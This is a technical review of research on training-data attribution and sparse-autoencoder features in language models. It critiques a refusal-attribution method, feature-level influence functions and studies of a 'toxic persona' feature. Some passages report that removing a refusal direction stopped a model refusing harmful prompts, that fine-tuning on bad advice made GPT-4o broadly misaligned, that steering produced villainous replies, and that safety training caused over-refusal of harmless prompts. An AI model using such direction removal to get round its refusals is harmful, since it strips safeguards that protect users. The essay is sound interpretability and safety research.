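They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on layer 10 of the model. They chose this layer by computing a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. When they removed the direction at layer 10, the model refused none of 16 harmful prompts, and when they added it, the model refused 15 of 16 harmless ones.

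From the SAE they kept the 75 features whose average strength differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. For each evaluation prompt, they recorded the strengths of these features as one row of a matrix X. They recorded the log-probability that the model's reply begins with "I can't" as one entry of a vector Y. (The phrase covers about 88% of the model's refusals.) Ridge regression then finds the 75 coefficients W that minimise

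‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term makes the predictions XW close to Y, and the second keeps the coefficients small. Setting the gradient to zero gives UW = XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI, and so

W = U⁻¹XᵀY

The regression predicts how likely the model is to refuse a prompt by multiplying each feature's strength by its coefficient and adding up the results. In one example, a user asks for a story that portrays people with a genetic mutation as inferior. A feature for systemic harm and discrimination has a strength of 2.33 and a coefficient of −2.58, so it contributes about −6. A feature for stereotypes about protected groups contributes about −3, and a feature for general requests contributes +0.9. The total over all features is about −31. The regression predicts refusal only when the total is above −27.95, so it correctly predicts that the model will comply.

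These are some of the largest coefficients in a regression fitted only to harmful prompts. A positive coefficient predicts refusal.

| Feature label | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| General informational or conversational request (weak label) | +5.12 |
| Characterising religious or ethnic groups | −3.14 |
| Surface-form template (weak label) | −3.08 |
| Short instruction in the imperative | −2.93 |
| Explanatory or argumentative framing | −2.86 |
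| Systemic harm and discrimination | −2.58 |
| Conspiracy theories, and also corporate email | −1.90 |

Surprisingly, many features for harmful content predict compliance. Habibi and colleagues think this exposes gaps in the model's safety training. They have separate evidence for the religious and ethnic feature. The model refused 32% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, compared with 42.9% of prompts overall, and refusals became rarer as the feature activated more strongly.

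But the design of the regression also favours negative coefficients. A log-probability is never above zero, a feature's strength is never below zero, and the regression has no constant term. For a prompt with no active features, the regression therefore predicts a log-probability of 0, which means certain refusal. It can predict lower values only through negative coefficients. Without a check like the one above, a negative coefficient is thus weak evidence that the model fails to refuse the corresponding kind of request.

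The conspiracy feature is active on requests for Holocaust denial but also on requests for email subject lines, and they argue that the harmless emails make its coefficient negative. That could be true in a regression fitted to harmful and harmless prompts together, where the coefficient is −1.85, but it can't explain why the coefficient is almost the same when all the prompts are harmful.

The largest coefficient, +5.12, is also misleading. Its feature is active more often when the model complies, so on its own it would predict compliance. Habibi and colleagues think it offsets the negative coefficients of other features in the regression. A feature's coefficient therefore depends on the other 74 features and may not match how that feature alone relates to refusal.

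### How well the formula and labels work

To test the regression, Habibi and colleagues chose the cutoff that best separated refusals from compliance on 80% of the prompts and applied it to the rest. The baseline in this table is the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Evaluation prompts | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
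| 5,326 harmful | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| 3,986 harmful, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |

On the mixed set, the regression got only about 16 more of the 1,000 test prompts right than the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. It found some signal on the balanced set but still got more than a third of the prompts wrong.

The cutoffs, which lie between −25 and −29, are also puzzling. A log-probability of −28 is a probability of less than one in a trillion. Habibi and colleagues take this to mean that the model gives "I can't" a low probability even when it refuses. Yet in their retraining experiment, the same untouched model gave the phrase an average probability of 0.63 on harmful prompts, so the phrase must have been likely on most of them. Perhaps they formatted the prompts differently in the two calculations. If so, the regression may be predicting something other than how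 the model would really begin its reply.

The labels are better than the predictions. GPT-5.4-mini wrote them, and two researchers rated 25 of them against the 50 prompts that most activated each feature. A rating of 0.66 meant the label named the main topic, and 1 meant it covered more than 90% of the topics. The mean rating was 0.76, and the raters agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.648, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A typical label therefore gets the main topic right but leaves something out.

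### How one training pair changes the coefficients

SMDA scores each pair by actually taking a small training step, which avoids the need for a Hessian:

1. Update the model with one gradient step on the training pair.
2. Run the updated model on all the evaluation prompts. Record the change in each log-probability, ΔY, and the change in the activations at layer 10.
3. Use the SAE's encoder to convert the activation changes into changes in feature strength, ΔX. This conversion keeps inactive features at zero, so it misses any feature that the training step switches on.
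4. Calculate how the regression coefficients would change, then restore the original model and repeat with the next pair.

The formula for the last step comes from applying a small change to both sides of UW = XᵀY:

ΔU W + U ΔW ≈ ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY

Here ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX. Solving for ΔW gives

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY − ΔU W) + U⁻¹XᵀΔY

The first part is the effect of changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the second is the effect of changes in how likely the model is to refuse them.

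Suppose one feature has strengths of 1 and 2 on two evaluation prompts, the log-probabilities are −4 and −6, and λ is 5. Then U = 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 and XᵀY = −4 − 12 = −16, so W = −1.6. A training step raises both log-probabilities by 1, which adds (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3 to the coefficient. It also raises the feature's strength on the first prompt by 0.5. This second change makes ΔXᵀY = −2 and ΔU = 1, so the first part of the formula is (−2 + 1.6)/10 = −0.04. The coefficient therefore rises by 0.26, to −1.34, and the feature predicts compliance less strongly than before.

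To get one score for the whole pair, Habibi and colleagues multiply each coefficient's change by its current value and add up the results:

score = ΔW · W = Σ ΔWⱼ Wⱼ

In the example, the score is 0.26 × (−1.6) ≈ −0.42. It is negative even though the training step made refusal more likely on both prompts, because the score measures whether the coefficients move further in the direction they already point. For a negative coefficient, moving further means predicting compliance more strongly.

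This matters because Habibi and colleagues later use the sign of the score to decide whether a pair moved the model towards refusal or away from it. They could determine this directly from the average change in log-probability on harmful prompts, which they have already measured.

They also chose not to divide each score by the size of the pair's gradient, because doing so reversed the order they expected between the refusals and the harmless answers. The expected order in the final scores is therefore not independent evidence that the method works.

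### The murdered warthog

One training pair consists of a request for a story about murdering a warthog and a refusal. The table shows some of the coefficients this pair changed. The z-score compares each change with those the other training pairs cause in the same coefficient, so a z-score of 2 means the change is two standard deviations above average.

| Feature label | Change in coefficient | z-score |
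|---|---|---|
| Violent or sadistic scenes | +0.298 | 2.88 |
| Characterising religious or ethnic groups | +0.532 | 2.03 |
| Demeaning requests about protected groups | +0.204 | 1.94 |
| Fraud, hoaxes and misinformation | +0.463 | −1.88 |
| Permission to use copyrighted work | −0.126 | 1.88 |
| Trivia and harmless everyday queries | +0.944 | 1.78 |

In the first row, the refusal of a violent story shifts the feature for violent scenes towards refusal by an unusually large amount, as one would hope. But the same training pair also shifts features for religious groups and harmless trivia towards refusal, and a feature for copyright requests towards compliance. Habibi and colleagues call this cross-feature interference and attribute it to training steps that change weights the model also uses for unrelated requests.

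The warthog pair pushes the copyright feature towards compliance, but unusually weakly. The change is negative and its z-score is positive, which means that an average training pair pushes the feature further towards compliance. The copyright result is therefore less striking than it looks. The warthog pair also pushes fraud and hoaxes towards refusal less than an average pair does.

This training pair shifted the coefficient for religious groups unusually far towards refusal, but all 200 pairs shifted it in that direction, including the harmless instructions with helpful answers. The refusals shifted it more than the harmless answers did, mainly because they raised the probability of "I can't" more. Both had about the same effect on the feature's strength.

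The refusal with the largest effect on this feature followed a request to identify why someone cannot speak English. Habibi and colleagues point out that language ability is closely related to national origin and ethnicity. That plausibly explains this pair's effect, but not why harmless answers shift the coefficient in the same direction.

### Changes in the model and changes in the formula

The missing constant term could explain part of it. Suppose a training step makes "I can't" slightly more likely after every prompt. A constant term would absorb the whole increase, but without one, the regression has to spread it among the features. This happened in the example with two prompts, where both log-probabilities rose equally and the coefficient still rose by 0.3. A refusal about a warthog could then change the coefficient for religious groups without changing how the model treats religion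 in particular.

Correlated features cause a similar problem. If the features for violence and for demeaning language are often active on the same prompts, the regression splits their shared effect between two coefficients, and a small change in the data can shift that split. One feature's coefficient may therefore change because of a change in the other feature.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that SMDA explains changes in the formula, not in the full model, and that it misses any effect their 75 features do not capture. But the changes in log-probability that go into the formula are real measurements. One could test whether the warthog refusal makes the model more likely to refuse questions about religion by comparing the changes on religious prompts with those on other prompts, without a regression. The regression is useful only if it reveals something that this comparison would miss,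 and its low accuracy makes that doubtful.

The choice of features may be one reason for the low accuracy. The features differ between harmful and harmless requests, but the regression has to predict refusals, and the model complied with 37% of the harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, chose features that separated harmful prompts the model had refused from harmless ones it had answered. They also read the features immediately before the reply, where they expect to find the model's decision as well as its representation of the request. Habibi and colleagues read them slightly earlier, at the token that closes the user's message. Most of their feature labels describe kinds of request, which fits this explanation.

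Another option is to choose features by their causal effect, as Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. This can select very different features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a model that refuses some questions and answers others wrongly. Several features made up its refusal direction, but only one of them produced the opening token responsible for the direction's causal effect.

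The scores also depend on the evaluation prompts. The rankings of training pairs were similar for the two large sets of harmful prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.862 and about 40 of the top 50 pairs in common. This high correlation is unsurprising because the smaller of these sets is a subsample of the larger. Rankings from the mixed set had lower correlations with the others, from 0.63 to 0.72.

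The results became unreliable with samples of 2,000 harmful prompts. On average, the refusals scored slightly higher than the harmless answers in some samples and much lower in others (the standardised difference ranged from 0.20 to −1.04). Habibi and colleagues recommend larger evaluation sets, but these alone won't solve the problem, because the score barely separated the two groups even on the large harmful sets.

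### Retraining without the suspicious pairs

To test whether SMDA can identify training pairs that do more harm than good, Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all 200 pairs and on two filtered sets.

The automatic filter removed 47 refusals and 39 harmless answers from pairs whose scores looked wrong for their type. For example, it removed a harmless answer if, judging by its score, the answer seemed to push the model towards refusal more than a typical refusal did.

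For the other filter, two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusals with unexpected scores. They looked at the five feature coefficients that each pair raised most and the five it lowered most. They flagged a pair if none of these ten features was relevant to the request with a coefficient that changed in the right direction. They removed 34 refusals and no harmless answers. They agreed moderately on which pairs to flag, with a kappa of 0.57.

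This review may have flagged pairs for effects that nearly all pairs have. In one example, a refusal to compare the advantages of different penis shapes mostly shifted a feature for general harmless questions. Habibi and colleagues take this as a sign that the pair teaches the model to be less informative. But that shift has a z-score of only 0.46, so many other pairs shift the feature about as much. Ranking the features by z-score, as they did for the warthog, would make unusual pairs easier to find.

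A language-model judge then read the first 30 tokens of each model's replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Precision is the share of refusals that were responses to harmful prompts, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
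| None (the original model) | 0.850 | 0.949 | 0.740 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 0.795 | 0.719 | 0.970 | 38 |
| After automatic removal | 0.800 | 0.727 | 0.960 | 36 |
| After human-reviewed removal | 0.840 | 0.774 | 0.960 | 28 |

Fine-tuning on all the pairs made the model refuse 23 more harmful prompts, but also 34 more harmless ones. The automatic filter improved accuracy by one response out of 200. The human-reviewed filter did better, with ten fewer refusals of harmless prompts and one fewer refusal of a harmful one. The original model was still slightly more accurate than all the fine-tuned ones. Whether fine-tuning was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one.

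Habibi and colleagues also measured the probability of "I can't" on all 5,000 prompts in the mixed set. The human-reviewed filter again had the highest accuracy, at 0.867, compared with 0.843 for all the pairs, 0.842 for the automatic filter and 0.812 for the original model. But this measure favours the fine-tuned models, because every refusal they trained on begins with "I can't", while the original model sometimes refuses in other words.

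The human-reviewed filter's advantage on so many prompts is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of prompts. SMDA could still have little to do with that advantage, because the training sets differ in other ways.

| Training data | Refusals | Harmless answers | Training steps (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 pairs | 100 | 100 | 38 |
| After automatic removal | 53 | 61 | 21 |
| After human-reviewed removal | 66 | 100 | 31 |

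The human-reviewed set has the lowest proportion of refusals, at 40%. Removing any 34 refusals might have made the model refuse fewer harmless prompts. Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples make models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. With 2,000 such examples, their model gave overcautious replies to more than half of a set of safe prompts. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) reports that this problem also gets worse as training continues, so training for fewer steps may have helped too.

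A fairer test would compare the human-reviewed filter with removing 34 randomly chosen refusals, keeping the number of training steps the same. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* includes a random control of this kind. The test should also use separate prompts for choosing the pairs and evaluating the models, since Habibi and colleagues used overlapping ones. They trained each model only once, so the test would also need several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. They acknowledge all these gaps and call the experiment preliminary.

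Another, simpler explanation for the false refusals is that models learn them from the short statement of refusal that opens each training response. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 256 refusals from the same safety dataset, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions. When each refusal began with such a statement and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. When they deleted the statement and kept the reason, it answered 71%. The model became only slightly less safe, as its compliance with harmful prompts rose from 2% to 6% on one benchmark and stayed at 2% on another.

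Even an opening that did not express refusal made the model answer fewer harmless prompts. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reason reduced the share answered from 71% to 44%. Kim and Kim conclude that a repeated opening encourages the model to rely on superficial cues in the request.

All 100 refusals in the SMDA experiment begin with the same sentence, which may have caused many of the fine-tuned model's 38 refusals of harmless prompts. Ranking the training refusals against one another can't reveal this, because they all share that sentence. Deleting it from every training refusal and retraining would test this directly.

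## Splitting one training example's influence among its features

All the refusals in the SMDA experiment open with the same sentence, and a single score for a whole refusal can't separate that sentence's effect from the effect of the rest. Dividing an example's influence among its parts might separate them. Grosse and colleagues divided influence among tokens. Yu and colleagues argue that token scores are unreliable and divide influence among SAE features instead.

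### What a token's score measures

A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on each predicted token. The text's gradient and influence score are therefore also sums over these tokens. Each token's share of the influence score is the effect of the weight update from that token's loss.

Grosse and colleagues warned against reading this share as the influence of the token itself. The update at a token depends on activations that carry information from earlier tokens and on gradients that carry information from later ones. If a model gathers information about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop's share can include the influence of the words before it. When they traced why a model completes "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen", the scores highlighted the word "of" in the most influential text.

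Estimating the effect of erasing one token, either as an input or as a prediction target, gave more sensible results. The most influential input was "water", and the most influential target was "hydrogen". *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a related approach, which measures how much each training token's log-likelihood differs between two updated versions of the model.

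Yu and colleagues object that token scores assume independent tokens. Tokens in a text are strongly correlated, so a token's score mixes its own effect with those of its neighbours. The scores do mix effects, but the formula does not assume independence, because the token scores add up to the example's whole score however correlated the tokens are. The error is to treat a token's score as the effect of that token alone, which Grosse and colleagues had warned about. A second, more straightforward objection is that the method needs a loss that adds up over tokens, which a task with a single label per example does not have.

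### From one gradient to a score for every feature

The alternative has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on a task, freeze it, and train an SAE on the activations of a middle layer.
2. Run a training example through the earlier layers and the SAE's encoder to get its sparse code r. Treat r as the input to the later layers.
3. Compute G(r), the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters of the later layers. The example's influence is −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ G(r), where g_test and H also cover only those layers.
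4. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to G(r), and use that contribution in place of G(r).

For feature j with strength rⱼ, the estimated contribution is rⱼ · ∂G/∂rⱼ, which gives the score

Iⱼ = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ (rⱼ · ∂G/∂rⱼ)

The score leaves out anything the example taught the earlier layers.

Calculating ∂G/∂rⱼ directly is slow. G has one entry for every parameter in the later layers, and each feature needs its own pass through the model. Yu and colleagues avoid this by changing the order of the derivatives. They first compute s = H⁻¹ g_test, which stays fixed for a given test question, and combine it with the training gradient into a single number, P = sᵀG(r). The order of differentiation does not affect the result, so

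Iⱼ = −rⱼ · ∂P/∂rⱼ

One backward pass from P gives its derivative with respect to every feature. This cut the time for each pair of training and test examples from about 40 seconds to 2.2 seconds on a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and from about 60 seconds to 4.4 seconds on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Grosse and colleagues had already swapped the order of differentiation in the same way to score all of a text's input tokens together.

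For example, suppose the later layers have two parameters, with s = (1, 2) and G(r) = (r₁r₂, r₁). Then P = r₁r₂ + 2r₁. If the feature strengths are r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3, P is 10 and the training example's influence is −10. The derivatives of P are r₂ + 2 = 5 and r₁ = 2, so the features score −10 and −6. These scores add up to −16 instead of −10 because the method counts the full product r₁r₂ in both scores.

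An exact method raises all the features together from zero to their actual strengths and averages the derivatives along the way, which here gives −7 and −3. Yu and colleagues derive this version but use the faster version in practice. Even the exact version leaves a remainder, G(0), that belongs to no feature.

They say a positive score indicates that the training and test gradients agree, but the minus sign in their formula makes the score negative when the gradients agree.

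### Returning to the words

Yu and colleagues show the result as text by multiplying each feature's influence by its activation on each token, then colouring the token by its dominant feature. They interpret features by reading the highlighted words.

One test question is why the Earth's rotation makes Orion appear to change position, and the most influential training example is a question about when that rotation makes the stars appear to move. Feature 1338 highlights "Earth rotating on its axis" and "across the sky", and feature 1835 highlights words such as "causes", "appear" and "daytime". Yu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a shared concept instead of isolated word matches. But the two questions also share much of their vocabulary, so this case doesn't show which explanation is right. For a question about deep-sea animals, the retrieved example is relevant mainly because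 "angler fish" is one of its answer options.

The two questions in a medical case are less similar. The test question is about which airways a wheezing child's illness involves, and the training example is about identifying a classic sign of severe asthma. The shared features highlight wheezing, reduced airflow and difficulty breathing.

The colours also bring back some of the original problem, because a feature's activation on the word "sky" can depend on everything before it. A highlighted token is still not necessarily the one that mattered. Yu and colleagues accept that the token view is only a projection and consider the scores for examples and features more reliable.

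### What inserting the SAE costs

The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, mostly in their instruction-tuned versions, and three sets of multiple-choice questions: OpenBookQA (school science), CommonsenseQA and MedQA (medicine). Fine-tuning raised the instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 42.0% to 72.8% and Qwen's from 69.4% to 77.6%, so the fine-tuning data had an effect to trace.

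The explanation applies to the model with the SAE inserted, so the SAE must not change the model's behaviour much. Inserting it lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA by 0.8 percentage points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. Llama's accuracy would have fallen by only 0.2 points with the SAE at layer 13, but Yu and colleagues considered only layers in the middle half of the network, where they expected more useful features.

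### Orthogonal features can still depend on each other

The argument for using features instead of tokens is that features are closer to independent. Yu and colleagues support this by counting the pairs whose correlation is between −0.1 and 0.1, which they call near-orthogonal. These made up 2.0% of pairs in the activations entering the SAE and 98.67% of pairs of SAE features.

That second figure comes from an SAE with 16,384 features. For the OpenBookQA heatmaps, they used a smaller SAE with 2,048 features, and the share was 75.43%. They also give 64.9% for the text embeddings. In a follow-up, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, the same three researchers and others (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) warn that that paper's text figures compare tokens instead of features, so they are not a direct benchmark for an SAE.

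Features that are rarely active can also easily have a low correlation even when they are dependent. The larger SAE allows 256 active features per token, or one in 64. Suppose one feature is active on mentions of Monday and another on mentions of Tuesday, each on one token in 64 and never on the same token. They are dependent, since when one is active the other must be off. Yet their correlation is only about −0.016, so they count as near-orthogonal.

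An SAE also does not remove the correlation between tokens. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. SAE training nevertheless treats each token as independent of the others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise reports that features active on earlier tokens continue to contribute in the same directions later in the text.

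In some cases, an SAE works properly only if the underlying features are already independent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained an SAE on artificial data made from four known features. The SAE recovered them perfectly when they were active independently, but not when one was active only alongside another. In a language model, a feature for words starting with S can fail to activate on "short" because the feature for "short" has absorbed it. An influence score would then give the "short" feature credit that belongs to the more general one.

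Independence would not prevent double counting either. In the two-parameter example, the features interact because the gradient contains their product, no matter how rarely they occur together. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality does not guarantee independent meanings or separate causal roles.

### Removing and keeping the top features

In the main quantitative tests, Yu and colleagues mask features while the model answers a test question. For each question, they average each feature's influence over the retained training examples and rank the features by that average. They then either switch off the top k features or keep only those k, and compare the results with those from ranking features by activation strength, by frequency and at random.

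This table shows how often Llama's answer changed on OpenBookQA after they removed the features with the most influence.

| Features removed | SAE at layer 10 | SAE at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4% | 18.2% |
| 25 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| 50 | 64.6% | 46.0% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 65.6% |
| 200 | 100% | 86.2% |

Removing the most influential features did more damage than removing the top features under any other ranking, for both models on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. In the opposite test, keeping only the most influential features preserved more of the original answers at every size tested, from 25 to 200 features.

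These results are good evidence that the ranked features matter to the model's answers, but they don't show which training examples taught the model to use those features. The ranking averages over the examples, so shuffling the scores among the examples would not change the averages or the test results.

The other rankings were also fairly easy to beat, because none of them uses a feature's effect on the loss. A stronger alternative would multiply each feature's activation on the test question by the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that feature. This needs no training data. If it did as well, the masking tests would not support the training-data part of the method.

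The choice of training examples has a separate weakness. Computing influence for the whole dataset would take too much compute, so Yu and colleagues first keep only the 1 to 10% of examples whose gradients are most similar to the test gradient. The features are therefore used to interpret only the examples that pass this simpler filter. The filter does not use the Hessian, so it can discard examples that would have ranked highly after the correction for curvature.

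The Hessian correction may also be unreliable. Yu and colleagues calculate H⁻¹ g_test with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that assumes the loss never curves downwards. With batches of four or fewer examples, many scores collapsed to nearly zero, so they used batches of eight and 20 iterations. When Yao and colleagues later used conjugate gradients on image models, the largest score rose from 0.19 after 10 iterations to 3.31 after 160, and the two top-ten lists of training examples did not overlap. The method may be more stable on the language models, but their rankings also need to be compared across iteration counts.

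Yu and colleagues do not compare their method with standard attribution methods because, they say, the usual tests apply to whole examples and not to features. But their method also ranks whole examples, so they could remove the top-ranked ones, retrain, and see whether the model's answer changes more than after removing examples chosen by gradient similarity alone.

### Extending the method to images

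Yao and colleagues applied the method to vision-language models, which process an image as a grid of patches alongside the text. They call their version MOSAIC. A patch-level explanation is easier to check, since a feature active on the word "bottle" should also be active on the patches that show a bottle.

Ordinary SAE features often spread over most of an image, so the SAE was trained with three added penalties. One encourages each feature to concentrate on a few connected regions. Another encourages a phrase and its matching region to activate the same features, with the match determined by the model's attention. The third discourages correlated features. EK-FAC replaced conjugate gradients, and a separate derivative was kept for each position. The score for a phrase or region is the sum of its tokens' or patches' scores.

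The experiments tested Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B on image captions (VizWiz), chest X-rays (CheXpert) and questions about photographs (GQA). On GQA, the share of an image on which a typical Qwen feature was active fell from 68.8% with an ordinary SAE to 12.0%. Inserting the SAE at layer 19 of Gemma reduced accuracy only from 59.1% to 58.7%, but inserting it at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 33.2%.

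The masking tests gave results similar to those on text. Removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers on GQA, compared with 8.3% when the features were chosen by activation strength. Keeping just 64 features preserved 75.0% of the answers when they were chosen by influence, and 48.3% when they were chosen by activation strength. These tests have the same limitation as before, and Yao and colleagues leave stronger checks by retraining to future work.

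Some individual explanations look plausible. For an X-ray that the model classified as showing edema (fluid in the lungs), the most influential training example had a question about a different finding, consolidation, but its report described congested blood vessels in the lungs, a condition closely related to edema.

Yao and colleagues also recalculated influence after removing the image from each test question. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the ranking of features stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.80, while the rankings of training examples had correlations of −0.80 to −0.56. They conclude that the image greatly changes which examples support an answer but has less effect on the concepts involved.

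The negative correlations come mostly from the first filtering step. Removing the image changed the test gradient, so the candidates selected with and without the image overlapped by only 2 to 15%. An example selected in only one condition counts as influential there and not in the other, which pushes the correlation below zero. Among the candidates selected both times, the correlation was positive in five of the six combinations and reached 0.85. But every feature can be compared in both conditions, so the greater stability of the features may partly reflect how Yao and colleagues made the comparison.

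## Finding the training data behind an internal feature

Masking a feature can show that a model relies on it, but not which training data produced it. Researchers can look for that data by searching for texts connected with the feature.

An activating text makes a feature strongly active when the finished model processes the text. A forming text helped build the feature during training because its gradients changed the relevant parameters. Finding activating texts takes one pass through the model per text, while finding forming texts requires gradients and ideally a retraining test.

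How strongly a feature responds to a text can differ from how much training on that text changes the feature. Suppose the feature's strength on a text is w·x, where x is how much of some pattern the text contains and w is a learned weight, currently 1. Let e be how much the loss on the text would fall per unit of extra strength. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the text adds 0.1·e·x to w.

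| Text | x | e | Strength of the feature | Change in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.2 |

Text A activates the feature three times as strongly as text B, but more of this feature would not help the model predict text A, so training on text A does not strengthen the feature, while training on text B does. Text A may still have helped form the feature earlier in training, when e was larger, so the answer depends on when one measures. A text published after training ended, such as a villain's speech, can also activate the feature even though it could not have helped form it.

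### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied what changes inside GPT-4o when fine-tuning on bad advice makes it malicious in general. They found the feature responsible for much of the change in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before any chat training. The texts came from its pretraining data.
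2. They ran the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions on 44 test prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They added the direction of each of the top 1,000 features to GPT-4o's activations. They kept the ten that made the model most misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its replies coherent.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most, with a language model suggesting interpretations.

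The feature with the tenth-largest rise, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect on behaviour. On web text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In one passage, two wartime airmen joke about firing on mansions. Another, an article about an award for sexist remarks, quotes one of the winners. The article criticises the remarks, so a text can activate the feature without being toxic itself. In chat logs, the feature was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. It responded especially to jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unethical character, and separated these from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96.

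The steering experiments are good evidence that the feature affects behaviour. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o reply like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Adding the direction also lowered the original model's loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised the loss on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening the feature therefore makes bad advice easier to predict, which helps explain why fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens it.

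None of this shows where the feature came from. Steering tests the effects of activating the feature, not how pretraining created it. Wang and colleagues are careful to write only that the model "may learn" misaligned personas during pretraining. The web texts they present come from a public collection, not from the data they used to train the SAE. Even if GPT-4o saw these texts in pretraining, the experiments show only that they activate the feature.

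The web texts that activate a feature can give an incomplete picture of it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a related feature, the one whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. On the web, explanatory and instructional prose activates it most. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and no other feature is more active there. That marker would have been rare in the base model's training data, so later chat training probably attached the feature to the assistant's role.

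### Training on the activating texts

Vetter and colleagues went further and trained models on texts that activate a feature. They used the same approach to find harmful persona features in four open models. In one of these, Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature produced misaligned responses 62% of the time. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of these features. The top documents included stories about dark villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic commentary on many subjects.

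Next, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features. For 21 of the 23 features, the feature became more active on the test prompts. Fine-tuning on activating texts can therefore strengthen a feature that already exists. Testing whether similar texts created the feature in the first place would require adding or removing them during pretraining, which the researchers could not afford. They also don't know whether the models had already been trained on these documents.

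Strengthening the feature was not enough to make the models broadly misaligned. But Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned responses 10.4% of the time after training on new prompts and responses that a language model wrote based on the activating documents. The rate was 4.0% when the pairs were based on random documents. So the subject matter contributed, but only in combination with the chat format, the style of model-written text, or both.

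### The SAE's own training

An SAE feature depends on how both the language model and the SAE were trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. The language model's training data alone can't explain why the other features exist. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features become more reproducible when the SAE trains on more activations.

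The kind of text an SAE is trained on also affects which features it learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text could not represent a small Qwen chat model's refusal direction with a few interpretable features, while an SAE trained on chats did better. If a feature is missing, the SAE may have lacked suitable training data even though the model had learned the concept.

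Influence functions can also be applied to the SAE's own training, treating its weights as the parameters and the texts behind its activations as the training examples. One researcher made a first attempt in about 20 hours, using a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. For each of 20 features, the researcher scored 10,000 documents for influence and compared the 200 most influential with the 200 that activated the feature most. On average, the two lists shared roughly 125 documents, versus about four expected by chance. For a feature that responds to the word "short", the influential documents included articles about short films, short stories and cost curves in economics.

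The overlap is less informative than it looks because the method guarantees some of it. The influence calculation used the texts that most strongly activated the feature as test texts, and a sum of squared feature activations in place of the training loss. Both choices favour documents that activate the feature.

A second experiment avoided the first of these problems by testing what makes features split. Feature splitting happens when one SAE uses several features for something that another SAE represents with one. For each of 50 pairs of features, the researcher estimated which of 1,000 documents would push the two features' directions together or pull them apart. The researcher expected both features to be active on the same tokens in the documents that pushed them together. A few pairs fitted this, including one where both features responded to double hyphens, but there was no evidence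 for it across the 50 pairs as a whole. Neither experiment involved retraining an SAE, so these results are best treated as a demonstration that the calculation is possible.

### Which texts build an attention head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Chen, Luo and Pan, provides the best evidence from retraining about which training texts form a model's internal parts, but it covers attention heads instead of SAE features. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The paper mainly studies induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences. If a text has already mentioned Zorald Pfaff, an induction head makes "Pfaff" more likely after the next "Zorald".

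Their score changes the influence function in two ways:

I = −∇f(θ_u)ᵀ H_u⁻¹ ∇L(z)

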